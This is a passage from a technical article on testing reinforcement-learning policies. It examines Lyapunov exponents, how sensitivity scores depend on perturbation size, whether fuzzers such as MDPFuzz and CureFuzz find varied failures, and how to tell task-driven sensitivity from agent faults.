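| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 (618) | 0.0235 (392) | 781.4 | 866.4 |
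| Walker Stand | 0.1688 (55) | 0.0654 (141) | 973.0 | 961.6 |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 (57) | 0.1405 (66) | 948.6 | 950.7 |
| Walker Run | 0.1345 (68) | 0.1106 (83) | 646.3 | 698.4 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 (273) | 0.0283 (325) | 737.7 | 675.2 |

The penalty lowered the exponent in six of the seven tasks and raised it in Cartpole Swingup, from 0.0149 to 0.0235. The exponent became negative only in Pointmass. In Walker Walk, the penalty extended predictability by nine steps in a run of 1,000. These figures come from three trained policies per task and have no uncertainty intervals, so the small change in Cartpole Balance could easily be due to chance.

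*Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos* (Young, 2026) describes the penalty as a tuneable trade-off between task performance and predictability. These results show little sign of that trade-off, since reward fell in three tasks and rose in four. A stronger penalty might make the trade-off clearer.

The number of steps before two runs separate depends on both the exponent λ₁ and the size of the initial gap. In Walker Walk without the penalty, making the initial gap ten times smaller delays separation by ln(10)/0.1614, or about 14 steps, so better sensors help only a little. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) uses 1/λ₁ as the horizon beyond which predictions lose their meaning. Here that would be about six steps, which is much too short for an initial gap of 10⁻⁴ because the gap grows less than threefold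 in that time. Choosing the largest acceptable gap and calculating ln(largest gap/initial gap)/λ₁ gives a better horizon.

The fine-tuning method in *GIFT* reduced the exponents much further. Young and Pugeault run a trained policy from 128 starts and keep the run with the highest total reward as a reference. They then continue training with a new reward, which is highest when each observation matches the next one along the reference run. This reward replaces the original and covers every variable the policy observes. They applied this fine-tuning to SAC and to PPO, another common training method, using a newer version of the simulated tasks.

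| Task | SAC before | SAC after | PPO before | PPO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 0.0433 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.0065 |
| Walker Walk | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
| Walker Run | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 0.1068 | 0.0635 |
| Humanoid Stand | 0.0654 | 0.0057 | 0.0116 | 0.0036 |
| Humanoid Walk | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 0.0117 | 0.0048 |
| Humanoid Run | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 0.0096 | 0.0064 |

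The method reduces the exponent by a factor of eight to more than fifty for SAC, but by at most about three for PPO. In Walker Walk, PPO's exponent rose slightly, although the 95% intervals overlap. Young and Pugeault write that the reduction is about a factor of ten for both algorithms, but that holds only for SAC.

All the exponents are still positive after fine-tuning, so the sign test would classify these policies as chaotic or unstable. But with an exponent of 0.0047 per step, a gap of 10⁻⁴ grows to only about 0.011 over 1,000 steps, so the walker is predictable in practice for a task of that length. Comparing the separation time with the length of the run is more useful than checking the sign.

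A policy can have a low exponent and still perform badly. For example, a humanoid that falls over and stays down would be very predictable. PPO's exponents in the humanoid tasks were around 0.01 before fine-tuning, far below SAC's, but its average total rewards were 84, 28 and 12 out of a possible 1,000, compared with SAC's 937, 920 and 282.

### When the return has no slope

Wang and colleagues show that when runs separate quickly, the sensitivity score may never settle at a fixed value as the perturbation shrinks. They study an endless run in which a reward at step t counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

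A gap of size ‖Δ‖ takes about T = ln(1/‖Δ‖)/λ steps to saturate. Until then, the rewards in the two runs are still fairly close. Afterwards they can differ by as much as the reward function allows, but discounting has reduced their weight to γᵀ. Substituting for T gives γᵀ = ‖Δ‖^(−ln γ/λ), so

|difference in return| ≤ C × ‖Δ‖^α, with α = −ln γ/λ,

where C is a constant. This applies when λ is greater than −ln γ, meaning that the gap grows faster than discounting shrinks the rewards. The return is then Hölder continuous with exponent α, which is below 1. Dividing by ‖Δ‖ shows that the score can be as large as C × ‖Δ‖^(α−1), which has no upper limit as ‖Δ‖ goes to zero. When λ is less than −ln γ, discounting wins, and the score stays below a fixed limit however small the perturbation.

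Wang and colleagues mainly study training, where small changes to a policy's parameters can cause large changes in return. But they first prove their result for changes to the starting state, then use it to derive the result for parameters. The starting-state result therefore applies directly to paired rollouts, provided the policy is deterministic and changes continuously with the state.

For γ = 0.99, the threshold −ln γ is about 0.01, and all seven exponents for Dreamer V3 without the penalty are above it. In Walker Walk, α is 0.01005/0.1614, or about 0.06. Making the perturbation ten times smaller lowers the limit on the difference in return by only 13%, so the score can rise by a factor of 8.7. In Cartpole Swingup, α is 0.67, and the score can rise by a factor of only 2.1 for the same reduction. After the fine-tuning in *GIFT*, five of the six exponents for SAC are below the threshold,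 so the score would have a fixed limit in those tasks.

The result gives the worst case. For example, if every state earns the same reward, the return never changes, no matter how fast the runs separate. Young and Pugeault describe the return above the threshold as a fractal, a surface that stays rough at every magnification, but Wang and colleagues prove only that it can be a fractal.

The paper gives a simple system that reaches the limit. Its state is a number between −1 and 1, and the policy multiplies it by a factor θ at every step, stopping at either end of the range. The cost at each step is the distance from zero. A run that starts at exactly zero stays there and has zero cost, while any other run moves to one end and stays there. With γ = 0.99 and θ = 1.175, which gives an exponent of about 0.1614, the total discounted cost is at least 56 for a run starting at 10⁻⁴, at least 48 for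 one starting at 10⁻⁵, and about 10 even for one starting at 10⁻¹⁶. The highest possible total is 100.

#### Finite runs and random actions

Real tests are finite, and the scores used here add up rewards without discounting. Wang and colleagues note that the return over a finite run is smooth if the dynamics are, so in principle the score settles once the perturbation is small enough to avoid saturation during the run. If runs separate at a rate of 0.1614 per step for 1,000 steps, the perturbation must be below about 10⁻⁷⁰. 64-bit numbers near 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so no tester could apply such a perturbation to a joint angle. With any usable perturbation, the runs saturate early and spend most of their length apart. The difference in return then hardly depends on the size of the perturbation, and the score rises almost tenfold each time the perturbation shrinks tenfold.

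Shorter runs can bring the smooth range within reach. Rudd-Jones and colleagues derive a limit on how steeply the return over T steps can depend on the starting state. If one step stretches a gap by at most a factor K, and the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of state, the limit without discounting is

(Kᵀ − 1)/(K − 1).

With K = 1.175, this is about 18,000 for 50 steps and 58 million for 100, so a score can't be interpreted without knowing the length of the run.

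Randomness can make the return change more smoothly with the initial state. Rudd-Jones and colleagues show that if nearby states lead to similar distributions of next states, and discounting is strong enough, the distribution of returns and its average change gradually with the initial state, even though individual runs separate. This doesn't help in a deterministic simulator, where the distribution of next states is a single state that moves as fast as the trajectory does.

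Random choices by the policy can have a similar effect, because they average the return over many nearby trajectories. A policy that samples its actions may therefore have a smoother average return than the same policy when it always takes its most probable action. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) finds that this smoothing can help training but can also hide the right solution as if it were noise.

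### Reading a sweep over perturbation sizes

The tester should measure the score at many sizes, because one size can't show whether it has settled. The table shows these measurements for the simple system of Wang and colleagues, starting from zero, with 100 steps and no discounting.

| Size of perturbation | Difference in total cost | Score | Change in score from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
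| 10⁻² | 77 | 7,700 | |
| 10⁻³ | 63 | 63,000 | × 8.2 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 49 | 490,000 | × 7.7 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 34 | 3.4 million | × 7.1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 20 million | × 5.8 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 | 58 million | × 2.9 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.58 | 58 million | × 1.0 |

For the same policy and starting state, an initial perturbation of 10⁻² gives a score of 7,700, while one of 10⁻⁴ gives 490,000. Below 10⁻⁷, the score stays at 58 million because the gap between the runs no longer has time to saturate.

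For a real policy, the tester can choose disturbance sizes from just above the simulator's numerical precision up to the largest realistic disturbance, with at least two sizes for every factor of ten. Using the same random directions at every size ensures that differences between sizes don't come from different directions. It helps to plot the average absolute difference in return against disturbance size, with both axes logarithmic and the noise floor on the same plot.

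The slope of this plot shows how the score behaves:

- **About 1:** the difference is proportional to the perturbation, and the score is the same at every size in this range.
- **Between 0 and 1:** the score rises as the perturbation shrinks. With a slope of 0.4, it rises about fourfold for each tenfold reduction.
- **About 0:** the difference doesn't depend on the size. The runs may be saturating early, or the difference may be noise.
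- **About 2:** the return is probably at a peak or a trough, where small changes in either direction have almost no effect.

Wang and colleagues use a similar plot to test how smoothly the return depends on a policy's parameters. They draw many sets of parameters around a chosen one, with a spread σ, and plot the variance of the return against σ. Variance is a squared quantity, so a smooth return gives a slope of 2 instead of 1. For an inverted pendulum, they measured 1.98. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated a Hölder exponent of 0.43, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.86. These policies had randomly chosen parameters, so the results are weak evidence about trained policies. The same method can be applied to starting states.

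If the slope is near zero and the difference is clearly larger than the noise floor, the tester can plot each direction separately to distinguish a policy switch from chaos. If a start lies 10⁻³ from a boundary where the policy switches routes, perturbations that cross the boundary all change the return by about the same amount. Perturbations smaller than 10⁻³ can't reach the boundary, so the difference drops suddenly below that size. In chaotic runs, the difference stays large down to much smaller sizes. If the difference drops to exactly zero at the smallest sizes, rounding has probably erased the perturbation.

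The plot for a single direction may be jagged, as it was for the walker under SAC, where some perturbation sizes did far more harm than others. Averaging over directions smooths out these differences, so a tester looking for failures should also record the largest loss at each size.

The ranking of two starts can also reverse as the perturbation size changes. Suppose the return from start E changes smoothly, by 5,000 per metre, while perturbations of any size from start F change the return by about 20. At a perturbation of 10⁻² m (1 cm), E has a score of 5,000 and F has 2,000, so E is more sensitive. At 10⁻⁴ m (0.1 mm), E still has 5,000 but F has 200,000, so F is more sensitive.

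If the slope is close to 1, a single score describes the initial state well over that range of sizes. If it is close to zero, dividing by ‖Δ‖ only makes the score depend on the size the tester chose, and reporting the difference in return itself is clearer. For slopes in between, the tester can report the difference at the size that matters for the application, along with the slope and the length of the run.

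## What a high score says about the range of behaviour

Pang and colleagues take a high sensitivity score as a sign that an initial state can lead to diverse behaviour, and Mazouni and Gotlieb repeat the claim in their replicability study. Pang and colleagues compare the score to "energy", the weight that determines how much time an ordinary software fuzzer spends on an input.

He, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the same claim for a different score in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*. Their fuzzer, CureFuzz, runs the policy from an initial state and from a perturbed copy of it, then measures the distance between the two final states. They define this distance as the probability that the initial state will trigger diverse consequences, but it can be far larger than 1, so it isn't a probability. They also call it "robustness", although a larger value means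 a less robust policy.

A reasonable argument supports the claim. Pang and colleagues use similar random noise to score an initial state and to alter it, and CureFuzz uses the same function for both. The score is therefore a sample of the results the fuzzer will get when it alters that state. If one small alteration changes the outcome a great deal, others probably will too. But one pair of runs can show at most two kinds of behaviour, however different the runs are.

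### The size of a change and the number of kinds

Suppose a warehouse robot has to fetch a parcel and take it to a loading bay, and consider three starting states:

- **Beside a ramp:** half of all small perturbations make the robot roll off the edge, which costs it 80 units of reward. The average score is high, but the robot only ever does one of two things.
- **Between four parcels:** the parcels are identical and equally far away, and a slight turn at the start decides which one the robot fetches. Every run earns the same, so the score is zero despite four kinds of behaviour. CureFuzz's score is also zero if the robot always parks in the same spot at the bay.
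- **In an aisle:** the robot always takes the same route to the same parcel, a little faster or slower. The score is low but above zero, so this start ranks above the one with four kinds of behaviour.

The score also depends on how the designer set the rewards. Doubling the penalty for falling off the ramp doubles the score of the first start, even though the policy behaves as before.

Even when only two outcomes are possible, the score does not measure diversity, because it compares a perturbed run with the unperturbed run, whereas diversity depends on how much the perturbed runs differ from one another. The table shows the score and the diversity for the start beside the ramp, assuming that the unperturbed run succeeds.

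| Share of perturbed runs that fall | Average difference in return | Chance that two perturbed runs differ in kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 8 | 18% |
| 50% | 40 | 50% |
| 90% | 72 | 18% |
| 100% | 80 | 0% |

The score and the diversity rise together up to a share of one half, after which the score keeps rising while the diversity falls. In the last row, the robot succeeds only from the exact original start, so the score is at its highest even though every alteration produces the same fall. That start is ideal for finding failures but useless for finding varied behaviour.

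Most starts of a well-trained policy probably belong near the top of the table, where few perturbations change anything. The claim could therefore be true as a tendency across many starts even though it fails for some. Experiments would need to test whether the tendency exists and how strong it is.

### Failures found by the fuzzer and by random testing

Mazouni and Gotlieb compared MDPFuzz, a fuzzer by Pang and colleagues, with random testing. They used the four tasks from MDPFuzz's original evaluation (CARLA, ACAS Xu, Coop Navi and BipedalWalker) and added cart-pole, lunar lander and Taxi. They ran each campaign of 5,000 tests with five random seeds, or three for CARLA.

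Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the fuzzer with and without its coverage guidance, which keeps an altered initial state if the run from it passed through unfamiliar states. Both versions found more failures than random testing in every task except lunar lander, where all three methods were about equal. The version without coverage guidance found 175% more failures than the full version in ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA, and it did at least as well in the other tasks. The full version also took more than twice as long in every task except CARLA, where the extra time was not significant. They tried 20 combinations of settings for the coverage guidance and found none that justified using it.

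Mazouni and Gotlieb suspected that the failures in lunar lander were spread evenly, which would give a guided search nothing to follow. Their map of four million starts, described earlier, showed that the failures were instead concentrated in certain regions, including one corner of the map. Near the edge of such a region, some perturbations lead to a crash and others to a safe landing, so a search that favours sensitive starts should have done well.

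The tie is still only weak evidence against the score. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 5,000 random tests find about 25 failures, with a standard deviation of about 5, so a modest advantage over random testing would be hard to detect. The fuzzer's initial sample of 1,000 starts would include only about five that fail. The fuzzer also doesn't return an altered start to the pool once it has caused a crash, so it can't alter that start again to reach similar ones.

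The number of failures is a poor guide to how varied they are. Mazouni and Gotlieb drew two-dimensional maps of the failing starts with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. In four tasks, the three methods' failures were spread in much the same way. In ACAS Xu, the methods found partly different failures. In CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing found failures spread widely over the map, while both versions of the fuzzer concentrated on clusters that random testing covered less.

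The diversity claim would lead a tester to expect the opposite, but the maps are rough evidence. They compress 12 dimensions for Coop Navi and 406 for CARLA into two, and Mazouni and Gotlieb warn against reading too much into them. The maps also show only where the failing runs began and don't show what the agent did.

In their study of fault diversity, Mazouni and colleagues counted kinds of behaviour directly, using the descriptors and bins explained earlier. MDPFuzz covered about as many bins as random testing in lunar lander, BipedalWalker and Taxi. In BipedalWalker, it found 17% more failures but no more kinds of failure. When Mazouni and colleagues repeated the BipedalWalker analysis with other descriptors, MDPFuzz tended to find fewer kinds of failure than the other methods, by about 10% on average.

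In Taxi, by contrast, MDPFuzz's final states were about 40% further apart than those of random testing, although the number of behaviours was the same. A score based on the distance between final states, such as CureFuzz's, could therefore rise without the number of behaviours increasing. MDPFuzz also found 27% fewer failures than random testing, whereas in the later replicability study it found more, so its performance in Taxi is uncertain.

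### Many crashes, few kinds

Kang and colleagues compared random testing with five fuzzers, measuring both the number and the variety of the crashes. They ran each method five times on each of three tasks. They then reduced the trajectories of the crashed runs to their main directions of variation, grouped them into clusters and counted the clusters.

Three of the fuzzers have not been named yet. QDFuzz searches for varied behaviour with the method from the study of fault diversity. G-Model generates unusual initial states with a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it looks too similar to earlier ones. The table gives the averages for two of the tasks.

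| Method | Crashes, BipedalWalker | Kinds of crash, BipedalWalker | Crashes, CARLA | Kinds of crash, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in CARLA, BipedalWalker and MountainCar. In CARLA, it found nearly twice as many crashes as random testing but only a third as many kinds of crash. In BipedalWalker, it found 49% more crashes than random testing but 18% fewer kinds. In MountainCar, it found 5,861 crashes, compared with 5,731 for random testing, but every method's crashes formed two clusters.

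MDPFuzz found more crashes than random testing, even though it completed fewer tests in all three tasks. A larger share of its tests crashed, 15.2% against 6.6% in CARLA and 3.3% against 1.8% in BipedalWalker. So its guidance does lead to failures, but often to failures of the same kind.

Kang and colleagues choose the number of clusters with the silhouette coefficient, which measures how well separated the clusters are and requires at least two. A count of 2.0 is therefore the lowest possible, and could mean that all the crashes were alike. Still, the clusters seem to correspond to real differences. When Kang and colleagues looked closely at four BipedalWalker crashes, the two from one cluster were forward falls after the robot lost its support at low speed, and the two from another were backward falls.

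In CARLA, the failing starts found by MDPFuzz formed four clusters, and those found by random testing formed two. By this measure, MDPFuzz's failing starts were more varied, which conflicts with the t-SNE maps. However, they led to fewer kinds of crash than random testing's did.

Kang and colleagues suggest that guiding the search by sensitivity may trap it in a local optimum, where it keeps working on one promising area and neglects better ones. They also write that MDPFuzz does better on starts whose reward is highly sensitive to perturbation. They give no figures for either claim, but the first is plausible given how the algorithm works. If the fuzzer alters a start near the edge of a ramp, and the altered copy earns slightly less reward without crashing, the copy joins the pool. Because it is near the same edge, it probably also receives a high score. The pool can gradually fill with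 starts from which the robot falls off the same ramp.

The results show that favouring sensitive starts doesn't reliably produce a varied collection of failures, but they don't refute the claim about individual starts. Each of those starts may well have two kinds of outcome nearby, a delivery and a fall, even though all the falls count as one kind of crash. The cluster counts also leave out any variety among the runs that didn't crash.

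Kang and colleagues found that different methods caused crashes from almost entirely different initial states. A tester who wants to know the range of an agent's failures should therefore combine several methods, including random testing.

Variety can also matter for repairing a policy. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker policy on each method's crashes in turn and then ran all six methods again. Retraining on the crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which had found the fewest, reduced the number found by every method, by between 2% and 80%. Retraining on MDPFuzz's crashes reduced the number for five methods but raised SeqDivFuzz's from 85 to 105. SeqDivFuzz's crashes came from eight clusters of initial states but fell into only two clusters of behaviour, so variety in initial states may have helped more than variety in behaviour.

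### The missing ablation

All these results are for complete fuzzers. To find out what the sensitivity score contributes, an experimenter would have to run an ablation that removes only the score. Pang and colleagues ran an ablation of MDPFuzz, as did Mazouni and Gotlieb, but both teams removed the coverage guidance instead, so the reduced fuzzer still picked starts in proportion to their sensitivity scores.

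The reduced fuzzer also kept the rule that favours altered starts that lead to lower returns, and that rule alone could explain its whole advantage over random testing. The replicability study is good evidence that the coverage guidance is unnecessary, but it therefore can't show whether the score is needed.

Kang and colleagues may have tested the reduced version. They write that they adopted an updated version of MDPFuzz because the replicability study found that simpler guidance often works better. If they left out the coverage guidance, the narrow range of crashes came from the sensitivity score, the rule about lower returns or both, but their experiment can't show which.

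CureFuzz would be easy to test in this way, because the score is a separate term in the weight that it gives to each start:

E = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd.

Here r is the return, i measures how unfamiliar the run's states are, and d is the distance between the final states. The constants α, β and γ weight the terms, so setting γ to zero would remove only the sensitivity score. He and colleagues ask three research questions, none of them about the sensitivity term: how many crashes CureFuzz finds, whether its measure of unfamiliarity guides it well, and whether the crashes help to repair a policy.

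Comparing CureFuzz with MDPFuzz doesn't fill the gap, because both use a sensitivity score and they differ in several other ways. The results also disagree between studies. In BipedalWalker, He and colleagues report 658 crashes for CureFuzz and 126 for MDPFuzz, whereas Kang and colleagues report 1,000 for CureFuzz and 11,945 for MDPFuzz. He and colleagues reused the original code for altering starts, which had the faults described earlier. In Kang and colleagues' later study, CureFuzz ran out of starts within eight hours. It found 1,000 crashes in every repeat, the same as the number of starts it was given, which suggests that it drops each start after one crash.

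He and colleagues also report that CureFuzz finds more distinct types of crash. To count types, they divide the range of each state variable into bins and count the resulting cells that contain a crash. In BipedalWalker, where the state consists of ground types and needs no bins, each fuzzer's number of crash types equals its number of crashes. The two numbers are almost identical in Coop Navi, so counting types adds almost no information in either task.

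A suitable ablation would compare three versions of the same fuzzer:

1. One picks starts in proportion to their sensitivity scores, as now.
2. One picks starts from the pool with equal probability.
3. One uses the real scores but shuffles them among the starts, so that some starts still receive far more attention than others, but not because they are sensitive.

All three versions should have the same total number of runs, including those used to compute scores. If the versions with real and shuffled scores perform equally well, any benefit comes from something other than sensitivity. The experimenter should count the kinds of trajectory as well as the failures, because using the score could increase one and reduce the other.

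### Separation at the doorknob

The best support for the diversity claim comes from *UF-RNN* (Hiruma, Ito and Ogata, 2025), which uses a different measure of sensitivity. A simulated robot arm had to turn a doorknob and then push, pull or slide the door open. It was trained on five successful demonstrations of each movement. The three doors look the same, so the arm can't know which movement will work until it tries.

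The arm's neural network has a memory that it updates at every step. Before acting, it makes five copies of this memory, adds different random noise to each and predicts the motion from each copy up to ten steps (one second) ahead. It then continues from the copy whose predicted uncertainty falls the most.

Hiruma and colleagues calculated the Lyapunov exponent of the predicted motion at every step of the task. The exponent peaked where the motion could branch, such as when the arm grasped the doorknob and could still open the door in any of the three ways. Small changes to the memory grew fastest where the agent had the most options, as the diversity claim predicts.

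Two simpler versions of this network were tested for comparison. The one without the added noise or the predictions had a low and fairly constant exponent and rarely learned more than one or two ways to open a door, which also fits the claim. The other had noise but did not select between predicted futures. Its exponent peaked during the early movements, but it was less reliable at choosing the right way to open the door, which is harder to reconcile with the claim. Rapid separation therefore doesn't always indicate a useful choice between strategies.

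In a later test with a real arm, someone held a door shut as the robot pulled it. The full network tried short pushes and then went back to pulling, but the version with noise alone mostly kept pulling. This is direct evidence that the full network had more than one strategy available at that point.

The study only indirectly supports a test that perturbs starting states. Hiruma and colleagues perturbed the network's memory partway through the task, and the runs that separated were predicted movements, not actual ones. They also studied only one type of task, which they picked because it contains a clear choice.

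When two paired rollouts separate, the study suggests checking what the agent was doing at the step where the gap grew fastest. The separation probably reflects a choice between strategies if the agent was reaching for a doorknob or arriving at a junction, but probably not if its foot was slipping.

### Testing the claim directly

The diversity claim is about individual starts, so the most direct test measures the range of behaviour around each one and compares it with the score:

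1. Draw at least 50 starts from the task's ordinary distribution. A fuzzer's pool is unsuitable because the fuzzer has already favoured sensitive starts.
2. Compute each start's sensitivity score in the usual way.
3. Run the policy from 100 new perturbed copies of each start, using the same kind and size of perturbation. Reusing the runs from step 2 would create a link between the two measurements.
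4. Put the trajectories from all the starts together and sort them into clusters, with a distance or descriptor that suits the task. Clustering each start separately would make the clusters impossible to compare. The method must also allow for a single cluster.
5. For each start, find the share pₖ of its runs in each cluster k and calculate the entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ.
6. Rank the starts by score and by entropy, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

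The entropy H is zero if all the runs do the same thing, and it rises as they spread more evenly over more clusters. With H in bits, 2ᴴ is the effective number of behaviours, which is easier to interpret. Two equally common behaviours have an entropy of 1 bit and an effective number of 2.

The table applies this to the three warehouse starts, with a perturbation size of 0.01. The score is the average over many perturbations.

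| Start | Results of 100 perturbed runs | Score | Entropy | Rank by score | Rank by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside a ramp | 50 deliver the parcel, 50 fall | 4,000 | 1 bit | 1 | 2 |
| Between four parcels | 25 fetch each parcel | 0 | 2 bits | 3 | 1 |
| In an aisle | 100 take the same route | 100 | 0 bits | 2 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference between each start's two ranks. These differences are −1, 2 and −1, and their squares add up to 6. For n starts, the correlation is

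ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

A value of 1 would mean that the score ranks the starts perfectly by range of behaviour, and 0 would mean that it gives no information about the ranking. Here the score is misleading only because the example uses starts chosen to make it fail. Three starts are also far too few for a real test, since random rankings would agree perfectly one time in six. With 50 starts, a correlation above about 0.28 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

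It's worth calculating the correlation for two versions of the score, one from a single perturbation and one averaged over many. With a single perturbation, the start beside the ramp scores either 0 or 8,000. If only the averaged score predicts entropy, the idea is sound but the fuzzer's estimate is too noisy. If neither does, differences in return are a poor guide to behaviour in that task, and a score based on trajectories may work better.

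In a simulator with randomness, repeated runs from an unperturbed start may already fall into several clusters, so the tester should compare the score with the increase in entropy instead.

Entropy gives little weight to rare behaviour. If one perturbed run in 100 ends in a fall and the others all take the same route, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. A report should therefore give the number of clusters alongside the entropy. It should also give the number of runs, because a behaviour that follows 1% of perturbations has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

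For 100 starts, the test takes about 10,200 runs. At the speeds Kang and colleagues recorded for random testing, these runs would take about 12 minutes in MountainCar, 17 minutes in BipedalWalker and just over two days in CARLA. This is little time compared with the twelve-hour campaigns that fuzzing studies repeat for every method and task.

If the correlation between score and entropy is high, the tester should recalculate it using only the starts with two or more kinds of behaviour. Most of the correlation may come from starts where nothing changes, which have a low score and zero entropy. If it disappears without them, the score can help identify starts with more than one kind of behaviour, but it can't show which of those have the widest range.

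## Whether the sensitivity is a fault of the agent

A high sensitivity score can come from the task instead of the agent. Suppose a self-driving car is 40 metres from the stop line when the traffic light turns amber. It brakes at 5 m/s², so from a speed of v m/s it needs v²/10 metres to stop. At 20.0 m/s it needs exactly 40 metres, but at 20.1 m/s it needs 40.4 metres and would come to rest in the junction. At either speed, it can reach the far side, 55 metres away, before the light turns red. The rules of the road require it to stop at amber if it can, so a perfect driver brakes at 20.0 m/s and drives on at 20.1 m/s.

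Suppose the car loses 1 point for every second until it has crossed the junction, 100 for passing an amber light it could have stopped for, and 1,000 for stopping in the junction. Stopping and waiting for green takes 40 seconds in all.

| Speed | Return if it brakes | Return if it drives on | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 m/s | −40 | −103 | Brake |
| 20.0 m/s | −40 | −103 | Brake |
| 20.1 m/s | −1,040 | −3 | Drive on |

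Sensitivity is warranted where a perfect policy would show it too. The perfect policy's return changes by 37 when the speed changes by 0.1 m/s, which gives a score of 370. The same change in return between 20.00 and 20.01 m/s would give 3,700. A policy that always brakes would follow almost the same trajectory from both speeds, but from the higher one it would end up in the path of crossing traffic.

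### Where a perfect policy changes course

*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) describes an optimal policy as dividing the possible states into regions, each with its own best action. When only one variable matters, the boundaries are the values at which the best action changes, such as 20 m/s for the car.

Crossing a boundary doesn't always change the return much. If a robot has to go round a pillar, its shortest path goes left if it starts slightly left of centre and right if it starts slightly right. The trajectories differ, but near the centre the two routes are almost equally long, so a perfect robot gets almost the same return from both starts. The car's best return does jump, because the penalties change at 20 m/s.

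A large difference in return is therefore suspicious if the best possible return hardly changes. Write V* for the best possible return from the original start and V*_Δ for the best possible return from the perturbed one. At whichever start the agent earns less, it falls short of the best possible return by at least

|r − r_Δ| − |V* − V*_Δ|.

Suppose a robot earns a return of 310 from one start and 120 from another a centimetre away, and the best possible returns from the two starts differ by at most 5. From the worse start, the robot then falls short of the best possible return by at least 190 − 5 = 185. For the perfect car, both differences are 37, so the same subtraction gives zero.

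The formula also shows when a policy switches in the wrong place. Suppose the car's policy brakes below 19.5 m/s and drives on above it. At that speed its return drops from −40 to −103, while the best possible return stays at −40, so just above the switch the policy falls 63 points short. If the policy changes its choice only once between 19 and 21 m/s, a tester can locate the switch to within 0.01 m/s in eight further runs by halving the interval each time.

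Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, make a similar distinction for perturbed observations. They define a state's intrinsic neighbourhood as the permitted perturbed states that have the same best action as the original. Within this neighbourhood, a perfect policy does not need to change its action. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), proves that if the actions' values are continuous almost everywhere, the best action can change within a distance ε of a state only if that state is within ε of a point where actions tie for best or their values jump.

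Li and colleagues conclude that exceptions are rare enough in complex tasks to ignore. That is reasonable for one state drawn at random but less so for a whole run. If 0.1% of states were close enough to a boundary to be exceptions, a run that visited 1,000 independent states would have a 63% chance of meeting at least one. Fuzzers also search for such states. The definition suits tasks with a short list of possible actions, which is the case the theory covers. When actions are continuous, as in steering, the best action usually shifts slightly with every change of position, so almost no two states would share one.

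A policy can also change course when the task doesn't require it and doing so doesn't lower the reward, as the grid robot did when its battery charge changed. This isn't a fault if the policy is judged only by its reward.

### Low sensitivity without competence

A cart-pole policy that always pushes right drops the pole after about ten steps from almost any normal start. Two nearby starts usually give the same return, so the policy gets a sensitivity score of zero, the most robust score possible, even though it fails at the task.

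Methods that reward insensitivity can also favour a worse action. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a rule for choosing actions when the observation may be wrong. The rule takes each action's worst-case value and subtracts λ times its sensitivity. Suppose action A is worth between 80 and 120, action B is worth between 10 and 12, and sensitivity is the width of the range. With λ = 1, A scores 40 and B scores 8. With λ = 2, A scores 0 and B scores 6, so the rule picks B, even though A's worst outcome is far better than B's best. As λ grows without limit, performance stops affecting the choice.

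*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) gives an example with three states. A policy that acts at random in all three doesn't use its observations, so an adversary who falsifies them has no effect on it. The policy still earns some reward, but it isn't optimal when the observations are correct.

Comparing two agents' scores without their returns can also hide how much each agent lost relative to its original return. If a perturbation lowers one agent's return from 900 to 855 and another's from 20 to 10, the first agent's drop, and so its score, is 4.5 times larger, but the second agent lost half its return. Reporting the percentage lost helps if the returns are positive and well above zero.

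Even a competent agent may tolerate only the kind of perturbation it trained on. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) altered the screen images that Atari agents receive in ways that did not depend on the policy, such as blurring, rotation and shifts of a few pixels. Shifting the image by one or two pixels along each axis made an ordinary agent lose Pong by the maximum margin. Agents trained to resist small worst-case changes were more vulnerable than ordinary agents to several of these alterations. These tests changed observations rather than initial states, but a policy trained to tolerate changes in joint angle could similarly be sensitive to changes in its starting speed.

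### What the body contributes and what the policy adds

Young and Pugeault tried to separate the environment's contribution to the sensitivity from the policy's by also testing a controller that takes no actions. Its Lyapunov exponent was zero in all seven tasks, so small differences in state neither grew nor shrank exponentially over the long run. They conclude that the environments are naturally invariant to small perturbations and that trained policies directly influence their stability.

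The second conclusion is sound, but the baseline can't show how much of a walking policy's exponent is avoidable. A walker that applies no force at its joints collapses to the floor, where a small difference in hip angle has little chance to grow. A walking body has to stay upright and keep recovering its balance, so it visits states that the passive body never does. The baseline also earned far less reward than any of the trained policies, so its exponent of zero is another example of low sensitivity in an agent that performs the task badly.

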